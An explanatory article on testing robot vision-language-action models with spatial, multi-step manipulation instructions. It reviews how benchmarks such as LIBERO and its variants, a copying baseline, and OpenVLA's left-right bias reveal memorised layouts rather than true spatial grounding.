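# Multi-step manipulation instructions as tests of spatial grounding and object tracking in robot models

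## What these tests ask of a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most VLAs start out as vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text on the web and can answer questions about a picture but can't move anything. The term VLA dates from 2023, when Google DeepMind built the robot model RT-2 by training a VLM to write robot movements as text. Dozens of VLAs have followed. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 38 that do manipulation, meaning that they pick up and move objects.

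Researchers often test robot models with multi-step instructions whose meaning depends on how the objects lie on the table. A typical instruction might be "Put the block to the left of the mug under the right-hand cup, then move the mug to the tray." The robot has to work out whose left and right the instruction refers to, find the right block, keep track of it after the cup covers it, do the two steps in order, and close its gripper in the right place each time. An error in any of these can make the attempt fail, and several of the errors look alike to an observer.

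### From picture to movement

At each decision, the VLA receives the current image from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and how far its gripper is open. The VLM inside it, called the "backbone", turns this input into a large array of numbers that represents the scene and the instruction together. A VLM does not output movements, so developers attach a component, often called an action head, that converts those numbers into motor commands. *Pri4R* (2026) gives a compact formal description of this design. Some action heads pick from a fixed list of small motions. Others start from random noise and refine it over several passes into a smooth path.

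The output is usually an action chunk, a short run of movements. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, give an example in which the robot computes a chunk of ten movements, carries out five, then takes a new image, computes a new chunk and drops the five left over. Predicting ten at once keeps the motion steady, and stopping at five lets newer images correct the movement sooner. Only the images and the robot's state change during this cycle, while the instruction stays the same. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that π0, a widely used VLA, produces one new chunk every half second.

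Robot models vary a good deal in how often they take in a new image. World-action models (WAMs) predict future video or states together with the robot's movements. *Same Goal, Different Words* (Abbas, Seraj and colleagues, 2026) tested three WAMs that produce 32 movements at a time and run them at 15 per second, so the arm moves for about two seconds before the model gets a new image. If a block slips during that time, the arm continues with the movements already planned.

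A policy is any program that chooses a robot's next movements from what it observes. Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a chunk of actions A given the observation o at the same moment t. The formula includes nothing from before t, so the policy is memoryless and decides from the current images alone. Kadam and Parsa find that most VLAs are in effect memoryless. Long histories take a lot of computation to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that accompany the right movement without causing it.

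### Learning and scoring

VLAs learn mostly by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and movements, and each recording is called a demonstration. Training adjusts the network until, given a recorded image and instruction, it assigns a high probability to the movements the person made. Developers commonly train first on a large mixed collection (970,000 demonstrations for the open model OpenVLA) and then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller set from the robot and tasks they plan to use. Fifty demonstrations of a task are sometimes enough. For *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) recorded 200 for each of six tasks.

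When a robot trained by imitation follows an instruction in several steps, small errors can compound. An error can put the arm in a position that none of the demonstrations covered. The network has no example to follow there, so its next error is likely to be larger. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes this problem. A robot may therefore fail at the mug because it set the cup down slightly crooked.

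A rollout is one attempt by a policy at one task from one starting scene. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a rollout ends when the robot succeeds, runs out of time or triggers a safety stop, and the last two count as failures. The success rate is the share of rollouts that meet the task's stated end condition, so it depends heavily on how the testers define that condition. Tien-Smith and colleagues count an object as "left of" another if it finishes within three inches of it and within 45 degrees either side of directly left. Abbas and colleagues require a placement to hold for a full second, with the object nearly still and clear of the gripper.

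Conditions like these check only where objects end up, not how they got there. Abbas and colleagues point out that a cube can come to rest behind a bowl because the robot pushed the bowl forward. In the mug example, a robot could lower the mug over the block without moving the block. The tester has to decide beforehand whether that counts as putting the block under the mug.

### The instruction, part by part

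From the robot's side of the table, a block (A), the mug, an identical block (B) and the tray stand in a row from left to right. Behind them are two upside-down cups, one on the left and one on the right. A person sits opposite the robot and gives the instruction.

Spatial grounding means matching an instruction's words to the right objects and places. Tien-Smith and colleagues define it broadly to include properties, quantities and positions, as well as the decision not to act when nothing needs doing. Here, the robot needs to see the scene even to parse the instruction. The sentence could refer to a mug that stands under the right-hand cup, and only a look at the table, where the mug is in the open, rules that out.

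The robot must also work out whose left and right the instruction means. The person faces the robot, so the person's left is the robot's right. From the person's side, "the block to the left of the mug" is B and "the right-hand cup" is the cup on the robot's left. A robot that uses its own left and right will take A to the other cup. If it does so competently, it has made a wrong-target error, which is a competent movement to an object or place that the instruction did not name. A robot choosing one of the two blocks and one of the two cups at random would get both right one time in four, but one that always used its own left and right would never get both right, even though in one sense it understands the spatial words perfectly.

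A reference frame is the viewpoint from which left and right are judged, and people often leave it unstated. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows a scene in which a ball is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to its left from the viewpoint of a woman standing nearby, and to its right from the car's own. When nobody states a frame, English speakers tend to use their own viewpoint. The car has a viewpoint of its own only because it has a front. A sofa also has a front, and *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sofa facing the viewer, where a plant on the viewer's left is on the sofa's right. A mug has no obvious front, so the robot doesn't have to consider the mug's own left and right.

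Robots complicate the meaning of "left" and "right" because the camera may not share the robot's viewpoint. In Spa-Bench, left and right are defined from the robot's viewpoint, but one of the policy's two cameras faces the robot, so an object on the robot's left appears on the right of that camera's image. In *MotorMind* (2026), which steers a robot with a general VLM, "left" in the goal means the left of the camera image, while "left" in the output means a direction from the robot's base. The prompt includes a warning that a target on the right of the image does not necessarily call for the action "right". The same instruction about the same table could therefore have different correct answers in the two set-ups. A low score on "left" and "right" is hard to interpret without knowing which frame the testers chose and whether the training data used it too.

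Suppose from here on that left and right are judged from the robot's side, so that A is the block to move and the cup on the right is its destination. The robot has to settle which block is "the block to the left of the mug" before anything moves, because once the mug is on the tray at the far right, block B is also to the left of the mug. Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem in their scoring by fixing which bowl is "the left bowl" when the scene starts and keeping that label throughout. A memoryless policy has no such label. After both steps, it receives the same instruction and an image with a block in the open to the left of the mug, which looks much like a first step still to do. It may well lift the cup and add the second block.

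Block A, meanwhile, is out of sight, so the robot needs object permanence, the ability to act on the fact that an object still exists, and on where it is, when no camera shows it. The idea comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children develop it in stages over their first two years. *The Effects of Visual Discriminability and Rotation Angle on 30-Month-Olds’ Search Performance* describes the last stage, in which a child finds an object that moved unseen inside a container. Object tracking also requires keeping an object's identity and position correct while it or its container moves.

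The mug instruction requires little object permanence or tracking, because the robot never has to fetch the block again and only has to leave the cup alone. If the instruction also included "then give me the block", the robot would need object permanence. If the person swapped the two cups before the robot retrieved the block, it would need tracking as well. A policy without memory could then only guess, because the image would show two identical upturned cups.

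The remaining demand on memory is temporal consistency, which means doing the steps in the instructed order, once each, and keeping track of which are done. The order matters here because if the robot moves the mug first, both blocks end up to its left and the description no longer identifies just one. A memoryless policy can still complete many ordered tasks, because finished steps often leave a visible trace. For example, if the scene always starts with two blocks and only one is visible, the other must already be under the cup. The difficulty comes when two stages look the same but require different movements.

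The robot must also close its gripper on the right spot. With one arm, it has to lift the cup, set it aside, move the block and bring the cup back without tipping it. Zhang and colleagues saw grasps fail because the gripper was less than a centimetre off.

### What a failed rollout leaves open

The table below sets out some ways the attempt could end and what might lie behind each.

| What the tester finds at the end | What could have gone wrong |
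|---|---|
| Block B under the right-hand cup, mug on the tray | The policy counted "left" from the person's side; or it moved the mug first and then chose between two blocks; or the words had no effect and the arm went where most demonstrations went |
| Both blocks under the cup | The policy repeated the first step after the mug had moved |
| No block under a cup, mug on the tray | The gripper missed the block; or the policy skipped the first step; or the cup knocked the block away as it came down |
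| Nothing has moved | The policy found no target; or the arm never left its starting position |

A pass-or-fail score combines all the rows, and watching the video helps but doesn't always show why a robot failed. Zhang and colleagues sorted most of the failures they saw into four kinds: missed grasps, badly timed releases, failures to follow the instruction, and gradual drift off course. In one case, a robot told to put a sponge in a pot started its routine for cleaning a dish. They note that several kinds can occur in one rollout, which makes the cause hard to assign. Tien-Smith and colleagues make the same point with the example of a robot that fails to place a green pen to the left of a red block. The policy may have misinterpreted "left", confused the objects or failed to grasp the pen, or its demonstrations may have covered too little of the table.

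An overall success rate does not identify which parts of an instruction a policy gets wrong, even over many rollouts. If an instruction has five parts and a policy gets each right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole instruction about 59% of the time. A policy that is perfect at four parts and gets the fifth right 59% of the time has the same score but needs quite different repairs. A policy can also succeed without using the instruction at all, by repeating a memorised path, if the blocks and cups always start in the same places.

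### Three ways to separate the causes

Test designers have three main devices for this, and each holds most of the task still while it changes one thing.

A test can change only the wording of an instruction. Abbas and colleagues reset the robot and the objects to the same start before each run and asked for one arrangement in different ways, for instance a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box, or the box to the left of the bottle. The robot should behave the same way each time. Swapping "left" for "right" should instead send the arm to the other of two blocks. If it goes to the same block, the robot is not using the word to choose.

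Test designers can change only the scene, moving the objects while keeping the sentence the same, as in LIBERO-PRO, which alters a popular set of simulated tasks. The relation between the new scene and the training data matters. Familiar configurations are scenes or pairings of words and objects that occurred in training, and held-out ones are those the designers deliberately excluded from it. Tien-Smith and colleagues explain their version with a toy case in which the policy learns "yellow" with a ball and learns to move a yellow cube under instructions that leave out the colour. The test instruction then names the yellow cube. Since the cube, the word and the movement are all familiar, a failure suggests that the policy has trouble combining them.

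Testers can also name the target outright. This gives a direct-instruction control, with the same scene and movement but no spatial reasoning needed. One instruction in Spa-Bench refers to "the crushed soda can closest to the airplane toy with propellers", and its control is "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl." For the mug example, one would paint the blocks and cups and say "put the red block under the green cup". If the robot succeeds at that but fails when the instruction uses "left" and "right-hand", its gripper is not the main problem. The comparison is imperfect because the two instructions differ in more than their spatial content, and in Spa-Bench the direct ones were also rarer in the fine-tuning data.

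Naming the target doesn't help the robot find a hidden block, though. Once a person has swapped two identical cups, one of which covers the block, "the red block" is no easier to find than "the block that was to the left of the mug". To isolate object tracking, the tester has to change the scene, for example by using glass cups, so that the robot makes the same movements without needing to remember where the block is.

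## LIBERO: high scores from memorised layouts

LIBERO is a collection of 130 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Each task has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations. Bo Liu and colleagues released LIBERO in 2023 to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns new tasks without losing old ones. Developers of VLAs now report scores on it more often than on any other test. They usually train on the demonstrations and report success on four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial suite, the instruction identifies a bowl by its position, as in "pick up the black bowl next to the cookie box". In the Object suite, the item to pick up changes, for example from salad dressing to alphabet soup, but it always goes in a basket. In the Goal suite, the scene stays the same and the task changes, for example from putting a bowl on the cabinet to turning on the stove. The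 Long suite has tasks with more steps.

Several VLAs now succeed almost every time on LIBERO. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) lists an average success rate of 97.5% for π0.5, the successor to π0, and at least 96% on every suite. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) tested nine public VLAs with the standard 50 rollouts per task, and six scored above 94%.

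The models earn these scores on the tasks they trained on. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task as an instruction, a background, a set of objects, their starting positions and a condition for success. Only the starting positions differ between training and testing in LIBERO, and the differences are too small to see. According to Emukpere and colleagues, each object starts within an area 2 to 5 centimetres wide. An arm that always goes to the middle of that area will therefore stop within about four centimetres of the object, even if the policy has not found the object in the image.

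### Copying the nearest demonstration

In November 2026, Grachev and colleagues measured how far a policy can get on LIBERO by copying. Their policy never learns to control the arm. It stores every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 in all, each with the chunk of movements that followed it. During a rollout it compares the current images, instruction and arm state with the stored ones, takes the 13 closest entries (at most one from each demonstration) and averages their movements:

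π(q) = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ, where αᵢ ∝ exp(−dᵢ/τ)

Here q is the current observation, aᵢ is the chunk stored with entry i, and dᵢ is the distance between that entry and q. The constant τ sets how heavily the average weights the closest entries.

This policy succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts, which is better than π0 (71.9%) and the compact VLA SmolVLA (82.2%), about the same as π0-FAST (90.6%), and below the other six. The researchers then left the instruction out of the comparison.

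| LIBERO suite | Copying policy, with the instruction | Copying policy, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Spatial | 88.0% | 77.6% |
| Long | 81.4% | 72.4% |
| Goal | 97.6% | 8.8% |

The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy without the instruction has to guess among them, and its 8.8% success rate is about what guessing would give. In the other three suites, the image usually differs enough between tasks to show which one it is. Later work calls the number of tasks that a scene leaves open its scene entropy. Even in the Spatial suite, where instructions include phrases such as "next to the cookie box", a policy without the instruction succeeds more than 75% of the time.

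This shows that copying can succeed on LIBERO, but VLAs might succeed in some other way. Grachev and colleagues compared eight VLAs and found that the movements of five were closer to the copying policy's predictions than human movements were in demonstrations the policy had not stored. However, π0 clearly needs its instruction. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025), hiding the instruction reduced π0's success from 98% to 11% on Object, from 95% to 14% on Goal and from 97% to 24% on Spatial. π0 could be using the words to find the named object, or as a label that selects one of its trained routines. Its standard LIBERO score would be the same either way, because the object is always in the position the routine was trained on.

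### Moving the objects and changing the words

To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, which changes the look of the objects in LIBERO tasks, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reproduces the benchmark's public leaderboard, where π0.5 scores between 92% and 98% when only the objects' look or the wording changes. When objects trade places, it scores 38% on Goal, 20% on Spatial, 17% on Object and 8% on Long, while OpenVLA and π0 score zero on all four. OpenVLA still has a total of 52%, because the total averages these zeros with tests in which the old movements remain correct.

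When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with a string of meaningless letters led to nearly the same movements. They show that last result on a single task, so Li's figures over whole suites are better evidence of how much a VLA depends on having an instruction. In another trial, a model could put the bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two.

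How often the models fail depends on how far the object is moved. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues moved only the object to be picked up. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero beyond 0.2 "units", and that of π0.5 beyond about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 of a unit is 7 centimetres. In their own run, π0.5 succeeded over 90% of the time at 7 centimetres, about 60% at 14, between 7% and 11% at 28, and never at 35. An arm that only replayed its training path would probably have failed at a shorter distance, since 7 centimetres is more than the width of the areas that LIBERO uses.

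The leaderboard's near-zero scores for all three models on changed tasks are less reliable. The benchmark's usual software reads the instruction from the file name, which doesn't change when the task does, so a tester may have given a policy the old instruction and scored it on the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which instruction each entry had received. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5 went from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction, with 53% on Spatial and 10% on Object. In the same re-evaluation, π0.5 scored 96% on reworded instructions, so it can handle a paraphrase of a task it was trained on.

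*LIBERO-Plus* adds changes to lighting, camera position, image noise and the arm's starting pose, in 10,030 test tasks. Some of its rewordings are severe, such as calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". When it moves an object, it keeps the relation in the instruction true, so the bowl next to the cookie box is still next to it. Its developers dropped test tasks that all or most of their baseline models had solved, so some fall from the LIBERO score is inevitable. On a sample of 420 tasks, Grachev and colleagues found that π0.5 fell from 97.7% to 85.5% and π0-FAST from 90.6% to 25.7%. Their copying policy fell least, from 91.7% to 82.4%. They point out that most of these changes alter what the cameras see but leave the correct movements largely unchanged, which suits a copying policy.

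A model trained on narrow data might simply never have had reason to look for the objects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, therefore recorded new training data as well as new tests. Their 2,520 demonstrations cover 600 tasks in 100 scenes, an average of six tasks per scene against 2.6 in LIBERO, so the picture alone rarely identifies the task. The tests have five levels, and each level adds a change to those before it. π0.5, the best of the five models they tested, scored as follows:

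| Level | What it adds | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in position | 65.2% |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2% |
| 3 | Objects trade places, and irrelevant ones appear | 36.0% |
| 4 | New colours, textures, sizes and unfamiliar objects | 24.1% |
| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0% |

Averaged over the five models, scores fell most at level 3 (12.7 points) and least at level 5 (3.2 points). The low score at level 1 is probably due partly to the training data, which has about four demonstrations per task compared with LIBERO's 50, and partly to a time limit of only 1.1 times the average human time. The order of the falls matches LIBERO-PRO, where a new arrangement also lowered scores far more than a new phrasing. For instructions with three or more steps, nearly every model scored close to zero.

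### Five objects and one verb

A success rate on any of these tests still counts both missed grasps and wrong choices as failures. Emukpere and colleagues at Naver Labs Europe designed an experiment to separate the two. A simulated arm faces an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker, and the instruction is always "grasp the" followed by one object's name. The movement is the same each time, so the instruction only determines which object to grasp.

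They widened the areas where objects could start in four steps, and trained the policy afresh at each step. The smallest areas, 4 by 6 centimetres, are close to LIBERO's. In the last step, they removed the areas and placed objects anywhere on a 35 by 50 centimetre surface. They generated the training data with separate control programs that had access to the exact position of every object, and kept only the successful attempts. This let them produce as many as 100,000 demonstrations.

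They also used three measures. Success means that the arm holds the named object at the end. Grasp-anything means that it held some object at some point, right or wrong. Reach means that the gripper finished within 5 centimetres of the named object. The results for SmolVLA, from 100 rollouts at each step, were:

| Where objects could start | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
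| Areas of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Areas of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 raised SmolVLA's scores by five to seven percentage points at the middle steps, but its score at the last step went from 2% to 1%. The last-step score of π0.5, which has about eight times as many parameters, rose from 4% to 6%.

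Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but no longer link the word to the object. Their measurements only partly support this. At the two middle steps, the arm nearly always finished beside the right object but grasped nothing in about half of all rollouts, so most of the fall from 90% to around 40% is a loss of precision. At the last step, reach was 4%, roughly what an arm would get by stopping at a random point, since about 4% of the surface lies within 5 centimetres of any one object. When they ran this step with a single object on the table, which removes the need to choose, success was 15%, so much of the collapse would have happened without any language problem. Choosing blindly between two objects should have roughly halved that rate. Instead, success fell to 2% and reach fell from 38% to 4%, so the second object disrupted more than the choice between them.

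Their second test gives a cleaner result because it keeps the objects in the small areas where grasping is easiest. Each object appeared in three of the five areas during training, and the researchers held back the other two for testing. SmolVLA had been trained on every object and every area, but not every pairing. On familiar pairings, it succeeded in 44% of rollouts and reached the right object in all of them. On held-out pairings, it succeeded in 0% and reached the right object in 2%.

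An arm that chose one of the five areas at random would have reached the right object about 20% of the time. The policy did so only 2% of the time, so something was steering it away, most likely towards the places where the named object had stood in training. It still grasped something in 31% of these rollouts, and almost all of those grasps must have been wrong-target errors. The policy did use the scene, because on familiar pairings it found the object whichever of three areas held it. It seems to have learned a few places for each word and to have searched only those.

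The experiment covers one movement in one simulator, and only the name in the instruction changes. It cannot show whether a model would do any better with "left of" or "behind".

### Swapping the word, swapping the fruit

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (August 2026) tried a more direct version of this test on π0.5 in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They used a version of the model fine-tuned on VLABench, another simulated benchmark, and a task in which the arm puts a named piece of fruit on a plate. They first changed the fruit named in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "peach", and kept the scene the same. The arm still went for the original fruit in all 10 rollouts. They then kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of the named fruit and another object. The arm grasped the named fruit in its new position in 3 of 18 rollouts.

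Each swap rules out an explanation that the other leaves open. In the second test, the arm mostly went to the pear's old position. A model that had learned to fetch the pear whatever the instruction was, which the first test left possible, would have followed the pear to its new position. With only 18 rollouts, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. The researchers call 3 in 18 a lower bound because an arm that reached the right fruit but failed to grip it would have counted as a failure.

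Li's experiments help explain how π0 can depend on its instruction and still go to the wrong place. For each task, Li averaged the network's internal activity at the instruction's word positions over 20 demonstrations. Adding this average back while the instruction was blank restored success to 94% on Object, 82% on Goal and 81% on Spatial, in effect triggering a whole routine.

Li then wrote 20 new tasks that recombine parts of old ones. For example, the training tasks might include putting the cream cheese in the bowl and putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, while the new task is to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. π0 succeeded at 9% of the new tasks, and none of the three other VLAs passed 21%. When Li started each rollout with the internal activity of the first old task and gradually shifted it to that of the second, π0's success rose to 83%. The model could already make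 the movements, but it did not combine them correctly when given only the new instruction. Because a person must name the two old tasks and set the pace of the shift, the method is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. Li also found that the models linked object names to places and reached for where the object had been in training.

### Acting from a list of detected objects

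Singh and Kanjilal blame these failures on the training data and the form of the input, and built a policy, RageVLA, to show that both can be changed. In simulation, they generated about 132,000 new demonstrations from LIBERO's by moving and turning nearly everything in the scene. They also added 20 paraphrases of each instruction. RageVLA's separate detector turns the main camera's image into a list of objects with their types, positions and orientations. A small network then computes the arm's movements from this list, the instruction, the arm's state and a compact summary of each camera's view.

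On the Object suite with objects in swapped positions, RageVLA succeeded in 96.5% of 200 rollouts, the same as in the original layout, while π0.5 succeeded in 19.5%. Over the full 500 rollouts, RageVLA scored 94%. Singh and Kanjilal then gave each object on the list another object's position, without changing the camera images. Success dropped to 21.5% in the original layout and 3% in the swapped one. A memorised path would still have worked in the original layout, so the drop there is strong evidence that the policy computes its movements from the positions it detects.

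The evidence about language is weaker, because the instruction stays the same in the swapped-layout test and the policy only has to match a name such as "orange juice" to an entry on the list. Changing the task in a familiar scene is a better test. The table compares RageVLA with π0.5, using the leaderboard's scores for swapped positions and the re-evaluation's scores for changed tasks, in which π0.5 received the right instruction.

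| Suite | Objects swapped: π0.5 | Objects swapped: RageVLA | Task changed: π0.5 | Task changed: RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17% | 94% | 10% | 96% |
| Spatial | 20% | 53% | 53% | 51% |
| Long | 8% | 51% | 18% | 42% |
| Goal | 38% | 36% | 22% | 20% |

RageVLA can switch from one named object to another, but it has no advantage over π0.5 on Goal, where the copying policy showed that the words are indispensable, or on Spatial when the task changes. Its training helps least with spatial language. If an instruction contained a relation such as "next to the plate", the researchers moved the objects only a little, to keep the sentence true. The policy therefore had few chances to learn that such a phrase can refer to a very different place. The detector also recognises only LIBERO's objects, which it learned from the simulator's labels. Singh and Kanjilal say that RageVLA does not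 understand goals outside its training, and they have not yet tested it on a real arm.

Another approach, *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a general language model to choose the target from the instruction and camera images, move the arm near it with ordinary motion commands, and call on π0.5 only for delicate work such as grasping. On LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and changed tasks, this combination reached 82.4%, compared with 50.0% for the same π0.5 on its own. That 50.0% is far above π0.5's 11% on the leaderboard for these tests, most likely because this copy had trained on all 130 LIBERO tasks.

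The 82.4% depends on practice. Before the test, the language model works on one example of each task, restarting as often as it needs within a time limit, and saves the commands that succeeded. Without these saved commands, the combination still reached 79% on the Goal suite with changed tasks, against 45% for π0.5 alone. With swapped positions, it reached 31%, against 42% for π0.5 alone. The language model thus made up for much of π0.5's weakness in choosing a target, but without practice it did not help with objects that had moved.

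## OpenVLA: instructions that differ only in left or right

On LIBERO, a policy can often ignore a spatial phrase and still succeed because the scene has one usual target. A scene with two possible targets removes that shortcut. *Nouns, Not Modifiers*, a 2026 study, used such scenes to test OpenVLA, the open model that scored zero on LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions. The tests ran in SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups so that researchers can test policies without the hardware.

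Each of the 20 scenes held two cans and a distractor object. OpenVLA received six types of instruction in every scene, and only the wording changed within a scene. Two types named the target directly, so they are controls. Two identified the target by distance, and two identified it by side, using the word "left" or "right".

| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target named outright | 90.0% |
| Target picked out by distance | 52.5% |
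| Target picked out by left or right | 47.5% |
| "Left" only | 15% |
| "Right" only | 80% |

### An average that hides a habit

OpenVLA had a directional default, meaning that it tended to go to one side whether the instruction said "left" or "right". It chose correctly in 3 of 20 rollouts on "left" and 16 of 20 on "right". Random guessing would produce 3 or fewer correct choices in 20 only about once in 800 attempts. The default does not show in the average for side, which was 47.5% (19 of 40). Like the average for distance, that is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two cans.

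A little algebra shows why the average misses this. Let L be the share of "left" rollouts in which the arm goes to the right-hand can, and R the same share for "right" rollouts. If the arm always goes to one of the two cans, then

average accuracy = ½(1 − L) + ½R = ½ + ½(R − L)

A policy that ignores the word has R equal to L, so its success rate averages 50% across the two instructions, whichever side it favors. One that always goes right scores 0% on "left" and 100% on "right", while one that picks a side at random scores about 50% on each. OpenVLA went right in 80% of "right" rollouts (R) and in at most 85% of "left" rollouts (L), since 17 of the 20 "left" rollouts failed and some of those may have ended at the distractor. The arm thus went right about equally often under either word.

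Testers therefore need to score each direction separately and make each side the target equally often. OpenVLA's overall score would be 67% if the right-hand can were the target in 80% of rollouts, but 28% if the left-hand can were. The 52.5% score on distance words needs the same check, since a policy that always took the nearer can would also average 50%.

The separate scores for "left" and "right" also help rule out confusion about reference frames. A policy that understood both words but judged them from the opposite viewpoint would score close to zero on each, whereas OpenVLA scored 80% on "right".

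### The right noun, the wrong can

In 93% of the failures, the arm reached for the wrong can rather than the distractor. If OpenVLA had not connected the word "can" to the cans, the arm should have reached for the distractor about as often as for the wrong can. The model seems to have used the noun and ignored the modifier that specifies which can.

A policy that tended to reach for cans would produce the same pattern without using the noun, but the controls make this unlikely. If they named each can in turn, a policy that ignored names could not have averaged much above 50% on them, and OpenVLA averaged 90%. The controls also show that the left-hand can was within reach. OpenVLA failed only 4 of its 40 control rollouts, so even if all four failures were on the left, it reached that can in 16 of 20 rollouts when the instruction named it, compared with 3 when the instruction said "left".

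*Nouns, Not Modifiers* concludes that spatial composition does not emerge from demonstrations alone. That is too broad a conclusion from one 2024 model that learned mostly from instructions naming objects. With 20 rollouts per word, the model's true accuracy could be from about 3% to 38% on "left" and from 56% to 94% on "right". Even so, accuracy is clearly higher on "right", but the rollouts were simulated and don't show how a real arm would behave. Spa-Bench tests this for placements to the left of an object.

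### Whether the VLM is to blame

OpenVLA was built from a VLM called Prismatic-7B, which may be the source of its trouble with "left" and "right". VLMs of that period were poor at such words. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) tested VLMs on photographs of household objects in unambiguous positions, such as a mug to the left of a plate. The best model chose the correct caption for 48% of the images. One explanation is that web captions rarely include phrases such as "left of", so models that learn from them get little practice.

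Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested whether rewording a prompt changes a VLM's answer. Their TableTest dataset has 4,032 computer-generated images of two objects side by side on a table. They gave eight types of prompt about left and right to three VLMs, each of which could name a single object at least 96% of the time. The table shows four of the prompt types, with A and B in place of the objects' names.

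| Prompt | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false: the A is to the left of the B | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Is the A to the left of or to the right of the B? | 51% | 98% | 85% |
| The A is to the [blank] of the B | 52% | 74% | 84% |
| The [blank] is to the left of the [blank] | 36% | 26% | 39% |

The same information in the picture answers all four prompts, yet Llama 3.2's scores range from 98% to 26%. The last prompt is harder because the model must also name both objects in the right order, but the first three require little more than a one-word answer. A tester who used only the second prompt would have concluded that Llama 3.2 could reliably tell left from right.

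InstructBLIP also favored one direction, but which one depended on the question format. When it had to pick the true sentence from four, it picked one containing "left" on only 7% of trials. When it had to fill in the missing word in "The A is to the [blank] of the B", it was correct 92% of the time if the answer was "left" and 12% of the time if the answer was "right". Averaging those two scores gives 52%, which obscures the bias, as averaging does for OpenVLA. Because the bias can reverse between question formats, a VLM's bias in answering questions is a poor guide to which direction a robot arm will favor.

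Llama 3.2 and Idefics2 did much better when Khemlani and colleagues replaced each image with two sentences describing it, scoring at least 85% on all eight prompts. The sentences stated which side each object was on, so this was an easy test of reasoning, but the result suggests that the models' main difficulty was connecting the words to the picture.

Kong, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *LRR-Bench*, tested more than 20 VLMs on harder spatial questions as well as easy ones. All are yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and the score corrects for guessing:

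score = 2 × (accuracy − 50), or zero if accuracy is below 50%

A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero. When asked whether an object was in a given part of the image, such as the bottom left, the best model scored 92 and human volunteers 95. The models did much worse on the other tasks. When the researchers pasted three small pictures into one image and asked where an object was within each, the best model scored 17, or 47 if the model reasoned in writing before answering, while people scored 90. When asked which way a camera had moved between images, the best model scored 16 and people 85. Larger models did better on most tasks, but additional training on 3D data did not help consistently.

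A model that can find an object in the bottom left of a picture has not necessarily learned "the can to the left of the mug", which depends on two objects. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared small VLMs on true-or-false statements about how two objects in a photograph relate, covering many relations besides left and right. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89%, Molmo 76% and Gemma 3 55%, which is not far above guessing. *SpatiaLab* (2026) asks broader and more realistic questions, including some about hidden objects and navigation. When the models had to write their own answers, the best VLM got 41% right, compared with 65% for people. Newer VLMs are very good at locating a single object, but uneven on relations between two objects and well behind people on harder scenes.

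Part of the difficulty may lie in how VLMs use their image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) examined ten encoders trained to match pictures with captions. Their standard matching score told "left" captions from "right" ones 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Another method of reading the same encoders reached 87% when it received the names of the two objects separately, but 63% when a program had to extract the objects and their relation from the sentence. The encoders therefore keep the information about left and right, but a system can still fail to retrieve it when given an ordinary sentence.

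### From the VLM to the arm

Testing OpenVLA alongside its own VLM gives more direct evidence on what it inherited. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) showed VLMs a scene with picture boards and asked whether a named board was there and, if so, whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right. An answer counted only if both parts were correct. With coloured boards, OpenVLA's VLM, Prismatic-7B, scored 96%, and seven newer VLMs each scored 100%. Prismatic-7B could therefore report a board's position in simple scenes before robot training.

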